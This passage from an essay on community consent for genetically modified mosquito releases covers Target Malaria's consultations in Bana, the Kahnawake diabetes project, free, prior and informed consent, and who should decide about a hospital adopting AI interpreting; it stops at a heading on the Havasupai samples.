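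Target Malaria's engagement staff then divided the unresolved issues into five themes, wrote practical questions under each and put them to 29 experts. About 30% were bioethicists, several were Indigenous people, and some came from conservation, humanitarian and development organisations, which the workshop had not covered. According to Sykes and colleagues, the clear conclusion was that the model should consist of questions for engagement teams to ask, since no fixed set of answers would suit every place. Although the project could not define "community" in advance, it could require its teams to work out a definition with local people, and it put the questions into a checklist for this purpose.

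Target Malaria's *Our community agreement model* (2023) summarises the result. The model contains 13 commitments, grouped under the same five themes:

- *Defining communities.* The project and the community agree on the community's boundaries and mark them out together.
- *Information and verification of understanding.* The project explains its current activities and its ultimate aims in a way that meets the community's needs.
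- *Consultation and community agreement.* The affected community decides, outside experts comment on the process, and the project documents it.
- *Monitoring the implementation of the agreement.* The project and the community agree on how to record whether the terms are carried out.
- *Dissenting voices and minority perspectives.* The project continues to engage with people who disagree, and to consider whether the decision needs reassessment.

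The commitments are meant to keep the approach consistent between countries, while national teams adapt the details to local customs and politics. The three-page summary describes the themes but does not list the 13 commitments, so a village that wants to hold the project to them would need the full list.

The model also distinguishes release communities, where the project proposes to release mosquitoes, from monitoring communities, where it proposes only to collect data. A release community decides about the release, while a monitoring community receives information and decides only about specific activities on its own land, such as mosquito collections. Some workshop participants had considered calling people in the wider affected area "bystanders", from whom researchers might need less agreement than from people who host the research. Others replied that a release does not act directly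 on any particular person, so in that sense everyone is a bystander, even in the release village.

This division is reasonable for the mosquitoes that the 2023 model covers, which are fertile and produce mostly male offspring. They carry no gene drive, and the modification becomes rarer over time. With a self-sustaining drive, a monitoring community that agreed only to the traps could have the same mosquitoes as the release community after a few generations. Thizy and colleagues asked what should happen if a trial covered several communities and they disagreed. They concluded that the communities would need a way to deliberate together, but did not design one because trials on that scale were unlikely in the medium term. Target Malaria originally wanted its new model to cover gene drive releases too, but narrowed it when it became clear that too much was still unknown, including the trial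 design and the regional policy on mosquitoes that cross borders.

The process itself also had a weakness. Both outside consultations on the new model were with experts, even though Sykes and colleagues, who all work or consult for Target Malaria, complain that others had proposed ways of governing gene drives without hearing from the communities concerned. The project drew residents' views from feedback on the earlier release, and residents are to help adapt the model locally only after the project has set its commitments and questions.

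Their complaint about official guidance is more convincing. They say it does not define the community a project must consult, provide a way to reach a decision, specify how much dissent is acceptable, or offer indicators for judging whether a procedure was ethical and legitimate. Each developer has to settle these matters for itself, and so helps choose the people whose permission it needs.

### Everyone affected or everyone subject

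Working out the boundary locally raises what political philosophers call the boundary problem. A group cannot decide who may vote by holding a vote, because it would first have to decide who may vote on that. Similarly, Target Malaria is supposed to agree on the boundary with the community, but it has to know roughly who the community is before it can ask. A team can start with recognised leaders, study how the place is organised and look for people whom the leaders may neglect, but it still needs some principle for deciding whether it has found everyone.

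Philosophers have mostly defended one of two principles for who should have a say in a decision. The all-affected principle includes everyone whose interests the decision affects. The all-subjected principle includes only those whom the decision binds, as a law binds those who must obey it. If a country builds a nuclear power station near its border, people across the border are affected by the decision but not subject to that country's laws.

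The all-affected principle seems the natural one for a mosquito release, but it is hard to limit. Robert Goodin, in *Enfranchising all affected interests, and its alternatives* (2007), argued that it expands until it includes almost everyone. Lagerspetz (2015) sets out the argument in *Democracy and the All-Affected Principle*. To illustrate it, suppose a team will release mosquitoes in either village A or village B. If only people actually affected by the final decision may take part, then only the chosen village should have a say, but nobody can know which village that is until the decision has been made. So both villages should have a say, because the decision could affect either one.

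But the team could also release the mosquitoes in a third village, or its funders could spend the money on bed nets in another country. Money or time spent on one purpose could have gone to another, so people all over the world have a possible interest in how it is used. Goodin accepted that the principle would, ideally, give "virtually everyone a vote on virtually everything virtually everywhere in the world". He admitted that this was impractical and suggested looking for workable arrangements that come close to it.

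Lagerspetz replies that the principle then fails at its original purpose, which was to show where to draw boundaries, because on Goodin's reading the ideal has none. It also does not follow that the largest feasible group is the next best choice, because the reasons against a world vote on a village's mosquitoes may also be reasons against a national one.

David Miller questions whether being affected entitles a person to a vote. In *Reconceiving the democratic boundary problem* (Miller, 2020), he points out that job applicants have a great deal at stake in an appointment, but nobody thinks they should sit on the selection committee. They can demand that the committee give their interests due consideration, which sometimes means consulting people and, less often, including them in the decision. This seems right for the taxpayers and distant objectors in the mosquito case, who are owed reasons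 and a fair hearing but do not need a power to refuse.

Miller generally prefers the all-subjected principle for deciding who should be included, because people who must live under a body's rules need protection against domination. Read literally, this principle doesn't cover a mosquito release, which involves no orders to residents. But Miller also describes a residents' association that plants trees and repaints buildings. The association coerces nobody, yet he thinks the residents should be able to take part, and he concedes that only the all-affected principle explains why. The case for including residents is stronger for a mosquito release, because it may affect their health and they cannot avoid it. This suggests a workable compromise in which people who face a serious effect they cannot escape get to decide, and other affected people receive due consideration.

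A two-stage proposal by Owen (2012) could help with the problem of where to start. *Constituting the polity, constituting the demos* defends a version of the all-affected principle limited to people who are actually affected. Under this proposal, affected people would decide whether to form a political unit, and the people subject to that unit would then get the vote within it. A project could follow the same order by consulting widely about where the boundary should lie before asking the people inside it for a decision. A neighbouring village would at least have a chance to argue that it belonged inside.

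### Lines that are too narrow or too wide

If the boundary is too narrow, the project gets permission from people who cannot give it on their neighbours' behalf. The release village may also receive attention, jobs and answers to its questions, while the next village gets the mosquitoes without these benefits. The authorities in Nasso, for example, still had unanswered questions when Moloo visited. One remedy is to extend the boundary, but Miller points to another. He distinguishes between the people who decide, the area where their decision applies and the issues they may decide. If these three do not match, any of them can be changed. So a team that cannot ask everyone within reach of a self-sustaining drive could use a self-limiting strain, which reaches fewer people.

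A boundary drawn too widely can leave the most exposed people outvoted. Lagerspetz imagines a vote on a decision that affects 1,000 people, in which a million unaffected people can also take part. Goodin thought this would do no harm because, if people vote only according to their interests, the million would have no reason to prefer either side. Their votes would be random and cancel out, so the 1,000 would decide. Lagerspetz answers that people also vote out of prejudice, mistaken beliefs or a wish to control how others live.

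Goodin's argument has a problem even if the million do vote at random. In a million coin tosses, the gap between heads and tails has a standard deviation of 1,000, so if all 1,000 affected people voted the same way, they would still lose about 16% of the time. If the million leaned slightly the other way, by 50.5% to 49.5%, their majority of 10,000 would almost always outvote the affected group.

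In a malaria project, the wider group may also have more influence per person. The communities with the most malaria are often rural and isolated. Roberts and Thizy observe that deliberations about health research usually leave these communities out, while people with more social or political capital sway the decisions. Widening the group could therefore reduce the influence of the people with the most to gain and the most to fear from the release.

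In a later essay, *Proximity Principle, Adieu*, which opens Fung and Gray's *Subjection, Interaction, Power, and Domination* (2024), Goodin argues that equal votes are roughly fair over time in elections because elections cover many issues, and a voter may care little about one law and a lot about the next. Votes in a body with a single purpose, such as a water board, don't balance out in this way. Agreement to one release is also a single decision, so a village outvoted by a city that has less at stake gets no later vote in which the city has more at stake. Giving more votes to people with more at stake would help, but Goodin warns that people would have a reason to exaggerate if the organisers simply asked them how much they cared.

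### Four possible lines for an AI system

Nearness helps identify the community affected by a mosquito release, but an AI system has no flight range. Goodin argues in his essay that living near one another mattered only because neighbours tend to interact more often, more deeply, over more matters and with greater certainty. He would give distant people who interact in these ways a say for the same reasons. For AI, a useful boundary would therefore follow a group that indicates such interaction as well as nearness does for mosquitoes. Four candidates are a jurisdiction, an institution, an occupation and a language group.

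| Boundary | Whom it leaves out | Who inside it could lose out |
|---|---|---|
| Jurisdiction, such as a city or country | Workers and customers elsewhere; often residents without a vote | Small groups with a lot at stake |
| Institution, such as a school or employer | Applicants, future members and outside contractors | Members with little power, such as pupils |
| Occupation | Customers, trainees and people in related jobs | Practitioners whom the professional body neglects |
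| Language group | Learners, descendants who no longer speak it, and neighbours who speak another language | Speakers of minority dialects |

Suppose a city hospital wants to replace its freelance interpreters with an AI system for patients who speak a minority language. Most of the city's voters will never need an interpreter and may care mainly about the cost, so if the voters decide, they can easily outvote the patients. A jurisdiction does have a government that can enforce the decision, and it fits the all-subjected principle well if the question is whether the law should permit such systems. But it leaves out an interpreter who works by telephone from another city, even if the hospital provides most of her income.

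The hospital is a more precise boundary. Its managers can identify the staff and current patients, and they can switch the system off. However, this boundary leaves out next year's patients and the interpreters, who are not on the staff. A vote of everyone in the hospital would also include surgeons and patients who never use an interpreter.

If the interpreters' profession decides, the people whose income is at risk have a real say. They also know what mistakes an automatic interpreter is likely to make. But patients who now wait hours for an interpreter have no vote, and neither do students training for the work. The interpreters have an interest in refusing even a system that would serve patients better. As with Miller's job applicants, a large stake is a reason to consider someone's interests, but it can also be a reason not to let that person decide alone.

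Defining the community as the speakers of the language has some support in Valentini's affinity principle (*Who Should Decide?*), which gives a say to people who share national, social or cultural ties. This definition suits questions about the language itself, such as whether a developer may train a system on recordings of its speakers, or whether machine-made text is changing how people write it. For the hospital's decision, it includes speakers in other cities who will never be patients there but excludes the doctors who have to rely on the translation. It may exclude relatives who no longer speak the language but want their children to learn it. Many language groups also have no body that can answer on behalf of all their speakers.

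None of the four groups should decide the hospital's whole plan, but the plan contains several decisions that different people could make. Patients who need interpreting, whichever of the four groups they belong to, have the strongest claim to refuse the system's use in their own appointments. The interpreters have a strong claim to negotiate over notice and pay, as the wider language group does over recordings and training data. The legislature can decide what any hospital may do. A single contract may settle all these decisions at once, so the hospital would have to separate them before signing it.

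This approach requires an identifiable adopter and a definite plan. When many people each use a translation app privately, no single choice seems to need a community's permission. Stilz argues in *Self-Determination and the All-Affected Principle* that some choices, such as whom to marry, belong to the individual even when they affect others, and using an app for one's own letters is plausibly another. Together, though, these choices can leave the interpreters without work. The boundary is even harder to draw for an open-weight model, because any of the four lines would be a guess about where the copies will go, much like a circle drawn around the first release of a gene drive.

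## Choosing representatives and sharing control of the project

A project team cannot negotiate with a thousand people at once, so after it settles the community's boundary, it needs a smaller group to negotiate with. That group needs both the right to speak for everyone inside the boundary and some control over what the project does. A group can easily have one without the other. For example, a chief whom everybody accepts may not see the plan until it is finished. An advisory board may shape every detail of a study even though no resident chose its members.

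### Consent from some communities, advice from others

In 2000 the bioethicists Charles Weijer and Ezekiel Emanuel argued that the protections researchers owe a community depend on the kind of community. Researchers should ask for permission if the community has a legitimate political authority, such as a legislative assembly, a mayor or a tribal council, that can make binding decisions for its members. A looser group may share a history or a culture but have no such authority. Researchers can ask its members for advice, but nobody can consent for them all.

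*What is the role and authority of gatekeepers in cluster randomized trials* (Gallo, Weijer and colleagues, 2012) applies the distinction between permission and consultation to such trials. Permission determines whether a study takes place, so a refusal stops it. Consultation concerns only how to run the study, and researchers may reject the advice if they have good reasons. In an Indian trial of breastfeeding education, researchers obtained permission from health authorities and community leaders before they asked anyone to take part. In an American trial of cancer prevention among Hispanic people, a board of community members advised on whether the activities suited local culture but did not give permission for the trial.

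Holding office is not enough to entitle a leader to give permission. Gallo and colleagues require that the leader's authority cover both the people concerned and the decision at hand, so a mayor who may close a road cannot necessarily enrol the town in an experiment. They consider a leader legitimate if the people significantly affected by the leader's decisions are widely content to have that person decide. Researchers can check this by talking to ordinary members as well as leaders, and if the answer is unclear they should consult the members directly. The test is imperfect, because people may seem content with a leader they are afraid to criticise, but applying it does require researchers to ask someone other than the leader.

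Gallo and colleagues also deny that a leader can consent on behalf of individual research subjects. Adults can decide for themselves, they have rarely authorised the leader to decide for them, and the leader seldom knows what each of them wants. If a chief makes a bad decision to join a drug trial, the damage is limited because each villager can still decline. Villagers cannot opt out of a mosquito release once the chief has agreed to it, so a release calls for stronger proof of the chief's authority than most medical trials do.

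The scheme is also demanding for AI developers. If a language group has no common authority, a developer could consult its members about a translation system but could not truthfully say that the group had consented.

Other places have several authorities. *Valid Consent for Genomic Epidemiology in Developing Countries* discusses malaria trials in Mali, where researchers sought the community's consent before approaching individuals. It argues that every social unit researchers consult must have a veto. This protects groups that a chief might ignore, but each extra veto makes a refusal more likely. If five units each had an independent 90% chance of agreeing, all five would agree only 59% of the time.

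### The argument that the state has already consented

Robert Steel, a bioethicist at the US National Institutes of Health, thinks that researchers rarely need a community's consent. In *Why Engage Communities in Biomedical Research?* (2026), he accepts that communities have a right to decide what happens where they live. But he argues that in a democracy they already exercise this right through elections, lobbying and law, so researchers get the community's permission by obeying the law. Local engagement can make research more respectful or more useful, but in his view researchers may weigh those benefits against other considerations, including the delay it causes.

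Steel adds that the case for asking a smaller community also supports asking larger ones, with no natural stopping point, much as Goodin found with the all-affected principle. His example is a French trial that gave gay men an antibiotic to prevent sexually transmitted infections. The trial could affect gay men who were not in it, which seems a reason to ask gay men as a group. But if the antibiotic encouraged resistant bacteria, the trial could also affect everyone else in France who is sexually active. He sees no principled reason to let one affected group decide, and a democratic state is the widest body with an accepted way of deciding.

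He makes a narrow exception for states that are undemocratic or that shut out the group concerned. In those cases, he compares the community to an unconscious patient with no relatives. Doctors should wait if the patient will soon wake and the choice depends heavily on personal values, but they should go ahead if delay would do harm and almost anyone would want the treatment. He would therefore allow a trial of cheap reflective roof coatings to reduce heat in a place where nobody could speak for the residents, but would be much more hesitant about research that offended local values.

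Steel's argument is convincing against a rule that every study needs local consent, but it is weaker for a release that affects only a few villages. The national electorate is then too broad a group to consent on their behalf, and a village of a thousand people has almost no influence on the law or the agency that issues the permit. Whether the state's permission counts as consent also depends on who governs. Burkina Faso had an elected government when Target Malaria released sterile mosquitoes there in 2019, but soldiers took power in 2022. On Steel's account, the 2019 permit could count as the community's consent, while a permit from the present authorities might not. The standing of a village's own agreement does not depend on the national government in this way. Steel's argument still allows states to require researchers to engage communities directly, and he notes that it is compatible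 with the view that states should require this where democratic oversight is weak.

### Sharing control in participatory research

In community-based participatory research (CBPR), residents share control from the research question to the results, and a single moment of permission matters less. A community advisory board of residents and people from local organisations represents the community during the work. A written agreement sets out what the board may decide and who does which part of the work. It can also cover who holds the data and on what terms others may use them.

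Control over results matters because a published finding can harm a group even if it names nobody. *The essential conditions needed to implement the Indigenous Youth Mentorship Program* reports a study in which the communities owned and controlled the data, and an advisory circle of Elders, community leads and researchers approved all findings before publication. Such a review can correct misreadings that outsiders would miss, but it could also let a review board suppress an unwelcome result. An agreement might therefore let the board delay a paper and attach its own interpretation, but not block publication.

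The Kahnawake Schools Diabetes Prevention Project, in a Mohawk community of about 7,900 people near Montreal, shows how these parts work together. *Understanding community-based participatory research through a social movement framework* (Tremblay, Martin and colleagues, 2018) traces the project back to 1985, when two family doctors suspected that diabetes was unusually common there. They found type 2 diabetes in 12% of adults aged 45 to 64, twice the rate in the general population. After the doctors presented their results, residents began to see the disease as something they could prevent. Community leaders then invited university researchers to help design a programme, whereas researchers more often approach a community first, with a plan already made.

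The partners won funding in 1994 and spent much of the next year or more on a shared vision and a code of research ethics. One partner later recalled complaining that they needed to get on and do things. Over three years, about 40 volunteers from local health, education, recreation and other services joined the advisory board, which supervised the project from design to assessment. According to *Diabetes Kahnawake experience* (McComber and Macaulay, 2016), the academics led the drafting of the code in 1995, and the community partners led its revision between 2005 and 2007. Staff and researchers bring recommendations to the board, which makes the final decision.

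The code binds the researchers. When Tremblay and colleagues wanted to study the project itself, they needed the board's approval before they went to the ethics committee at McGill University. *(Epistemic) Injustice and Resistance in Canadian Research Ethics Governance* explains that the board does its own reviews because university committees rarely included anyone from Kahnawake and knew little about how Mohawk traditions and values might bear on a proposal.

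The board is separate from Kahnawake's band council and its traditional government. Its power comes from the code that the researchers accepted, and from the community's health research council, which later recognised it as an ethics authority for diabetes research. A board like this can stop a study without having authority over residents, because it only has to bind the researchers. If it approves a study, each resident can still decline to take part. The same kind of board could reasonably hold a veto over a mosquito release. Approving the release is different, because the board would be accepting the mosquitoes on behalf of people who never gave it that power.

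### How much participation improves research

There is little evidence that sharing control improves research. Steel considers the existing data inadequate to show when empowering a community also improves health and when the two conflict. In 2012, *A qualitative study using traditional community assemblies to investigate community perspectives* noted that there was little evidence on how well advisory boards work in consultation. It examined an alternative, the *baraza*, a traditional public assembly in western Kenya. People there widely considered the *baraza* an acceptable place to review research proposals, but this does not show that the reviews improve the research.

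Poor records are part of the problem. *Engagement for genetic modification technologies in conservation*, by Nissen, Buelow and colleagues, cites an examination of 28 engagement activities in 14 projects on genetic control of disease-carrying insects. It was hard to tell who had taken part and what they had done, even where formal documents existed. Comparison is also difficult because a community that welcomes a partnership probably differs from one that does not, and nobody can observe what would have happened in Kahnawake without its project.

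Approval from a recognised authority can make it harder to recruit participants if many people reject that authority. *Community engagement and ethical global health research* describes politically divided villages on the border between Thailand and Myanmar, where approval from the government or from one faction hindered recruitment because residents suspected the researchers of taking sides.

Engagement does not reliably produce trust. In the early 2000s, researchers planned trials in Cambodia and Cameroon to test whether tenofovir, a drug used to treat HIV, could also prevent infection. In Cameroon, as Steel recounts, they had designed the trial after extensive research with women likely to enrol, but would not say who had taken part, to protect the women's privacy. Outsiders therefore could not see the consultation, and critics suspected a cover-up. In Cambodia, the team held many public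 meetings, at which people asked for insurance after the trial. The team could not grant this because the American funder could not commit money beyond the trial's end, and participants felt they were getting the same empty answers each time. After a public controversy, the authorities in both countries cancelled the trials.

Studies of physical activity, nutrition, weight and diabetes rates in Kahnawake have not shown a consistent improvement, so the case for sharing control rests more on fairness than on proven gains in health. The partnership did last, and when its first grant ended in 1997, local organisations paid for another year, which suggests that they valued it. After 2007 it had less money and attracted less attention, although schools and other partners took over some of its work. Most of this history comes from people close to the project. Of the 24 people in the discussion groups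 that Tremblay and colleagues held, 14 were current or past staff, board members or researchers, and only five were residents with no such role.

### How Bana chose its representatives

In Kahnawake the community invited the researchers, but in Bana, a village in Burkina Faso, Target Malaria's researchers proposed releasing sterile male mosquitoes and then had to find out who could accept or refuse for the village. The release took place on 1 July 2019. Bana had about 980 inhabitants in 2012, in some 130 family compounds. The Bobo founded the village and remain its main group, while Mossi and Fulani families count as outsiders however long they have lived there. Bana has chiefs and a village development council, but the Bobo traditionally have no central ruler, so it was not obvious that anybody had authority over such a decision.

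*Small-scale release of non-gene drive mosquitoes in Burkina Faso* (Pare Toe, Barry and colleagues, 2021) describes how the project's local team did this.

1. *Study of the village.* Researchers from the national health research institute, which runs the project in Burkina Faso, held 35 long interviews and 15 group discussions of eight to twelve people. They asked how the village made decisions, who held power officially and unofficially, and which groups others tended to overlook.
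2. *Draft list.* From these conversations the team drew up a first list of people who could legitimately express the village's decision.
3. *Check with minorities.* The team took the list to each part of the village, including minorities and vulnerable groups.
4. *Village meeting.* It then presented the list to the whole village for confirmation.
5. *Signature.* The institute's ethics committee reviewed the procedure and the form. In 2018 four representatives signed for the village: the chief, a councillor and two members of the development council's bureau. A project worker signed too.

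The form required long discussion. In Bana, people commit themselves by spoken word, but the researchers needed written evidence. The resulting four-page document included an information sheet and a page for signatures. In 2019, before the release, the team also asked the representatives to confirm their approval aloud. Developing the whole model took more than six months, according to *Engagement and social acceptance in genome editing for human benefit* (Barbosa, Pare Toe and colleagues, 2021). Engagement took about 23% of the project's budget in the country between 2016 and 2020.

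Under Weijer and Emanuel's scheme, the team was trying to establish an authority that might not have existed before. It did more than most researchers do by asking residents whether these particular people could speak for them on this matter. The private checks were probably more informative than the village meeting, because few people will publicly object to a list that includes the chief.

### Objections to the procedure, and the project's replies

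ETC Group, a critic of the project, and a few other civil society groups questioned whether the representatives were legitimate and whether the village had known enough to decide. Barbosa and colleagues, two of whom worked on the project, reply that the team took the matter back to the community. Residents confirmed their agreement to the team, to officials of the national biosafety agency and to some journalists. Barbosa and colleagues also see a dilemma in letting outsiders unaffected by the release overrule a procedure that the village helped to design. They are right that an international campaign group has no better claim to speak for Bana than its chief, but that does not settle whether the women and later settlers of Bana accepted the chief's answer as their own.

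All four signatories held office, and Pare Toe and colleagues give their positions but not their sex or ethnic group. The project replies that its auditors interviewed women, young people and ethnic minorities, who supported the choice of representatives, and that a survey found no significant difference between these groups' opinions of the release and everyone else's. But the survey mostly questioned heads of household, and in Bana the head is the oldest member of the family, so it could easily have missed a disagreement between a husband and wife or a father and son. The auditors also found gaps in the project's analysis of how power relations might affect the decision.

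Money is a harder problem. Target Malaria paid residents to catch mosquitoes or to let it collect them in their homes, and it trained 43 young villagers for the work. All but two households took some part in the research, so most had probably received money from the project before the village decided. For *Motivations and expectations driving community participation in entomological research projects* (2020), Barry, Toé and colleagues interviewed 85 residents in late 2017 and early 2018, shortly before the signing. The project described the payments as compensation for time, but some residents used a Dioula word that means gain or profit, and one collector said the job was good because of the money. A village leader also looked forward to seeing Bana's name "projected into the limelight".

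Barry and colleagues found that people took part mainly for protection from mosquitoes and malaria. This is only partly reassuring, because many residents valued the insecticide that the team sprayed indoors to collect mosquitoes, and kept treating it as protection even though the team repeatedly told them it was not a control measure. The interviews were also about helping with the collections, which people can welcome without wanting a release. Target Malaria funded most of the researchers, and the interviewees knew that it sponsored the study. However, the interviewer took no part in the mosquito work and spent three months in the village to gain people's trust.

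The payments were not wrong in themselves, since it would have been exploitative to leave residents unpaid for months of work. But a village may fear losing the income if it says no. A project could reduce that fear by guaranteeing the paid collection work for a fixed period, whatever the village decides.

The project also ran its own consent process. It supplied the information, helped design the procedure, compiled the list and collected the signatures. Barbosa and colleagues acknowledge that such a project could hide risks or exaggerate benefits. They argue that the people proposing a release have to do this work themselves to build trust and become accountable. They add that an ethics committee supervises them, as it would in a clinical trial, but the committee belonged to the same institute as the researchers. Pare Toe and colleagues doubt that a "neutral third party" would solve the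 problem, since people would have to trust that party too.

That is a good reason not to hand over the whole engagement to strangers, but it does not justify doing without any outside check. Someone the project neither employs nor pays could ask residents in private whether the right people are on the list, and publish the answers, without replacing the local team. Funding this may be difficult. Nissen and colleagues report concern that the Gates Foundation pays for the development of malaria gene drives, work on their regulation and public engagement about them.

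### Signs that an advisory board has no real power

A board without a veto can still be useful if the project is honest that the board only advises. Critics call it token participation when a project treats the board's existence as the community's consent. Nissen and colleagues reviewed 76 papers and found this common in work on genetic modification, where many activities teach people about the technology or record their opinions once, with no link to any decision. Critics usually cite Sherry Arnstein's 1969 "ladder of participation," which ranks forms of participation from empty rituals to arrangements that redistribute power. *Beginning community engagement at a busy biomedical research programme*, about a research centre in Kilifi, Kenya, uses a similar ladder. Telling people about planned research is near the bottom, and a legally constituted community group with a veto is at the top.

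Someone judging a board, whether for a mosquito trial or for an AI company, can look for these signs that it is near the bottom:

- Nobody has written down what happens if the board says no. The CIOMS guidelines, as Steel quotes them, advise settling in advance "who will have the final say", but they do not say who it should be.
- The board first meets after the team has chosen the site, the technology and the design, when little is left to change except the leaflets.
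- The project appoints the members and can remove them, and most residents could not name one.
- The staff who attend cannot grant what members ask for, as happened at the public meetings in Cambodia.
- Members depend on the project for their pay, or for everything they know about its risks.
- The minutes contain no proposal that the board altered, delayed or rejected. A board that helped to write the plan may have had little reason to object later, so it is worth asking what the plan looked like before the board saw it.

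## Obtaining Indigenous peoples' consent and attaching terms to data

An advisory board has only the powers a project agrees to give it. Indigenous peoples base their claim to decide on the right of self-determination, which no project grants. Under that right, a people freely determines its political status and pursues its own economic, social and cultural development. Free, prior and informed consent (FPIC) is the procedure for exercising the right, and it grew out of conflicts over removing Indigenous communities from their lands. FPIC was designed for one decision about one place, such as the site of a dam or a mine, so it fits awkwardly with gene drives and data, which travel beyond the place where people agreed to them.

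### What the four words require

In 2005 a workshop of the United Nations Permanent Forum on Indigenous Issues defined each element of FPIC. George, Kuiken and Delborne (2019), in *Articulating 'free, prior and informed consent' (FPIC) for engineered gene drives*, start from its definitions:

- *Free*: nobody from outside coerces, intimidates or manipulates the community.
- *Prior*: the community takes part in the decision before the activity begins.
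- *Informed*: the community learns, in an accessible form, the activity's purpose, procedure, size, duration, location and reversibility, along with its likely economic, social, cultural and environmental effects.
- *Consent*: the community approves, after a respectful consultation in which its own people take a full part.

The UN's Food and Agriculture Organization, quoted in *Governance, Engagement, Consent*, defines consent as a collective decision that the rights-holders reach through their customary procedures, and says they may grant or withhold it.

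In "free, prior and informed consent", it is hard to define what "prior" consent must come before. If a team asks a community just before a release, the laboratory may have chosen the species and the type of drive years earlier. "Informed" consent covers reversibility, so the developers of a self-sustaining drive would have to disclose that they know no reliable way to reverse its release. It is doubtful that consent is "free" where the project is also a main source of cash, as Target Malaria may have been in Bana.

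Two international instruments set out the standard. Convention 169 of the International Labour Organization, from 1989, binds only the roughly two dozen states that have ratified it. Governments must consult Indigenous peoples with the aim of reaching agreement, but the Convention requires consent only for relocation, and even then it provides a fallback procedure if people refuse. The UN Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples covers more situations. George and colleagues list its articles on new laws and administrative measures (19), hazardous materials (29), military activities (30), and land and resources (32). But the Declaration is not a treaty, and a community can seldom enforce it in court unless national law has adopted it.

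### Whether consent includes a veto

The wording of the UN Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples supports two answers to whether a state must obtain consent or only seek it. Articles 10 and 29 bar a state from relocating an Indigenous people, or storing hazardous materials on its land, without its consent. Articles 19 and 32 require the state to consult in good faith "in order to obtain" consent, but they don't settle what happens if the people refuse.

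James Anaya, then the UN's special rapporteur on Indigenous rights, thought that the presumption against going ahead with a measure without Indigenous peoples' consent grows stronger as its effect on them becomes more serious. But he concluded in 2009 that the UN Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples gives them no general veto over every measure that affects them. In a 2007 case about the Saramaka people of Suriname, the Inter-American Court of Human Rights required actual consent for large projects with a major impact on their territory.

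Many Indigenous representatives reject the distinction. *A Culturally Grounded Method for Dialogue Between Indigenous Peoples and Researchers* (Andi Arimuya, Bernardini and colleagues, 2026) describes a three-year dialogue on gene drives in which the Indigenous participants took particular care to explain their rights, "including the right to veto". Their position is logical, because a process in which a community's refusal changes nothing is consultation, whatever the organisers call it.

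Governments resist requiring Indigenous peoples' consent because a veto would limit their authority over national territory, and a small group could use it to block something that many others need. *Governance, Engagement, Consent* explains that US federal agencies must often consult tribes, but officials are reluctant to seek consent because no statute authorises them to make it the outcome of consultation. President Obama announced in 2010 that the United States supported the UN Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples, but nobody has since issued the directives and regulations that agencies would need to apply it.

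A self-sustaining gene drive belongs near the top of Anaya's sliding scale because it might remain on a people's land for good. It shares this permanence with hazardous waste, and permanence is a large part of why a later apology or payment would be a poor substitute for asking first. Supporters of malaria control will reasonably dislike the comparison, since the gene drive is meant to save lives. The case for a veto is weaker for a self-limiting release.

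### The 2018 decision on gene drives

In November 2018, the parties to the Convention on Biological Diversity, which include nearly every country but not the United States, adopted decision 14/19 on synthetic biology. They noted an expert group's conclusion that free, prior and informed consent (FPIC) "might be warranted" before a gene drive release that could affect the knowledge, livelihoods or land and water use of Indigenous peoples and local communities. They also called on governments to consider such releases, even experimental ones, only after case-by-case risk assessments and with measures in place to limit harm. They added a condition on consent, but its wording gives governments a lot of discretion.

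| Wording of the condition | What a government could do |
|---|---|
| "Where appropriate" | Decide that consent is not appropriate in this case |
| "prior and informed consent", "free, prior and informed consent" or "approval and involvement" | Choose among three standards, only one of which contains the word "free" |
| "sought or obtained" | Ask, receive a refusal and go ahead |
| "where applicable in accordance with national circumstances and legislation" | Point out that no national law requires consent |

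The third row matters most because of the word "sought". On a literal reading, a government meets the condition by asking for consent, even if every village says no.

Both sides nevertheless welcomed the decision. Campaigners did not get the moratorium they wanted, but Intellectual Property Watch (2018) reports that they hailed the text as a landmark. The Outreach Network for Gene Drive Research (2024) describes the same decision as "cautious but supportive" of the technology. Each reading has some basis, because the parties set conditions for a release and so accepted that one could take place. Neither reading helps a village much. George and colleagues point out that the Convention does not specify how to carry out FPIC, and that the standard becomes enforceable only when countries write it into national law.

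George and colleagues see the Convention's position growing firmer, from "might be warranted" in 2017 to a 2019 statement about assessments "involving the whole community". That is probably too hopeful, because the 2019 statement came from an expert group, and experts can recommend what governments will not accept. In August 2026 the Convention's scientific advisory body drafted a capacity-building plan, in *Synthetic biology* (2026), that calls for its users to "ensure" FPIC "in accordance with national priorities and circumstances". The plan's actions are voluntary, and a footnote defines FPIC as the three alternatives of 2018. Pacific island states had called for FPIC during the talks, according to Third World Network, as had the International Indigenous Forum on Biodiversity (IIFB). In its July statement, the IIFB (2026) said that many wild species are sacred to Indigenous peoples and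 local communities, and that little is known about how engineered microbes, bacteria and corals would interact with native ones.

The International Union for Conservation of Nature (IUCN), whose members include governments and conservation groups, has gone further. Under the policy IUCN (2025) adopted in Abu Dhabi, anyone proposing a synthetic biology application should acknowledge the right of affected communities "to agree or not agree through all stages". So a community that accepted cage experiments could still refuse the release. But the policy guides IUCN's own members and staff, and it too calls for applying FPIC consistently with national legislation.

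### What George and colleagues would require

George and colleagues want researchers to follow a fuller version of free, prior and informed consent, even where no law requires it. Their version consists of transparency, repeated consent by the whole community, and shared power over the technology's design.

Transparency means that the research team describes risks and uncertainties as candidly as benefits. The team also explains the alternatives, including doing nothing, because a village that hears only about the gene drive cannot tell whether it would prefer more bed nets. Repeated consent means that the team asks the community to decide again as the project develops. Sharing power means that the team develops the technology with the community from the idea stage, an approach that George and colleagues take from community-based participatory research.

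George and colleagues offer researchers two practical reasons to accept this. A community involved from the start is less likely to withdraw suddenly, because it will have raised its worries along the way, and the result is more likely to suit local values. Mice Against Ticks, a project to reduce Lyme disease on islands off Massachusetts, supports the second claim. Its researchers took their idea to residents early, and the project dropped the gene drive in favour of another method. However, as George and colleagues acknowledge, the residents resembled the researchers in education and wealth, so it is an easy case. In their own project, on gene drive mice for islands with invasive rodents, George and colleagues had held a workshop for a range of stakeholders but none for communities that might live with the mice, partly because nobody had yet chosen an island.

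Co-development also has a drawback that George and colleagues do not consider. People who have spent years helping to design a mosquito may find it hard to vote against it, and neighbours who took no part may see them as belonging to the project. A community would therefore do well to have different people make the final decision. George and colleagues do warn against letting local leaders become permanent gatekeepers, and suggest that researchers also consult people of lower status.

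Free, prior and informed consent (FPIC) has often gone wrong in land disputes. Critics call it a "bureaucratic trap" that companies have used to legitimise land acquisitions, and describe "good faith" negotiations that left communities dependent on the developer's charity. There is little reason to expect a gene drive developer to avoid these problems, especially one that pays for the consultation.

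### The Havasupai blood samples

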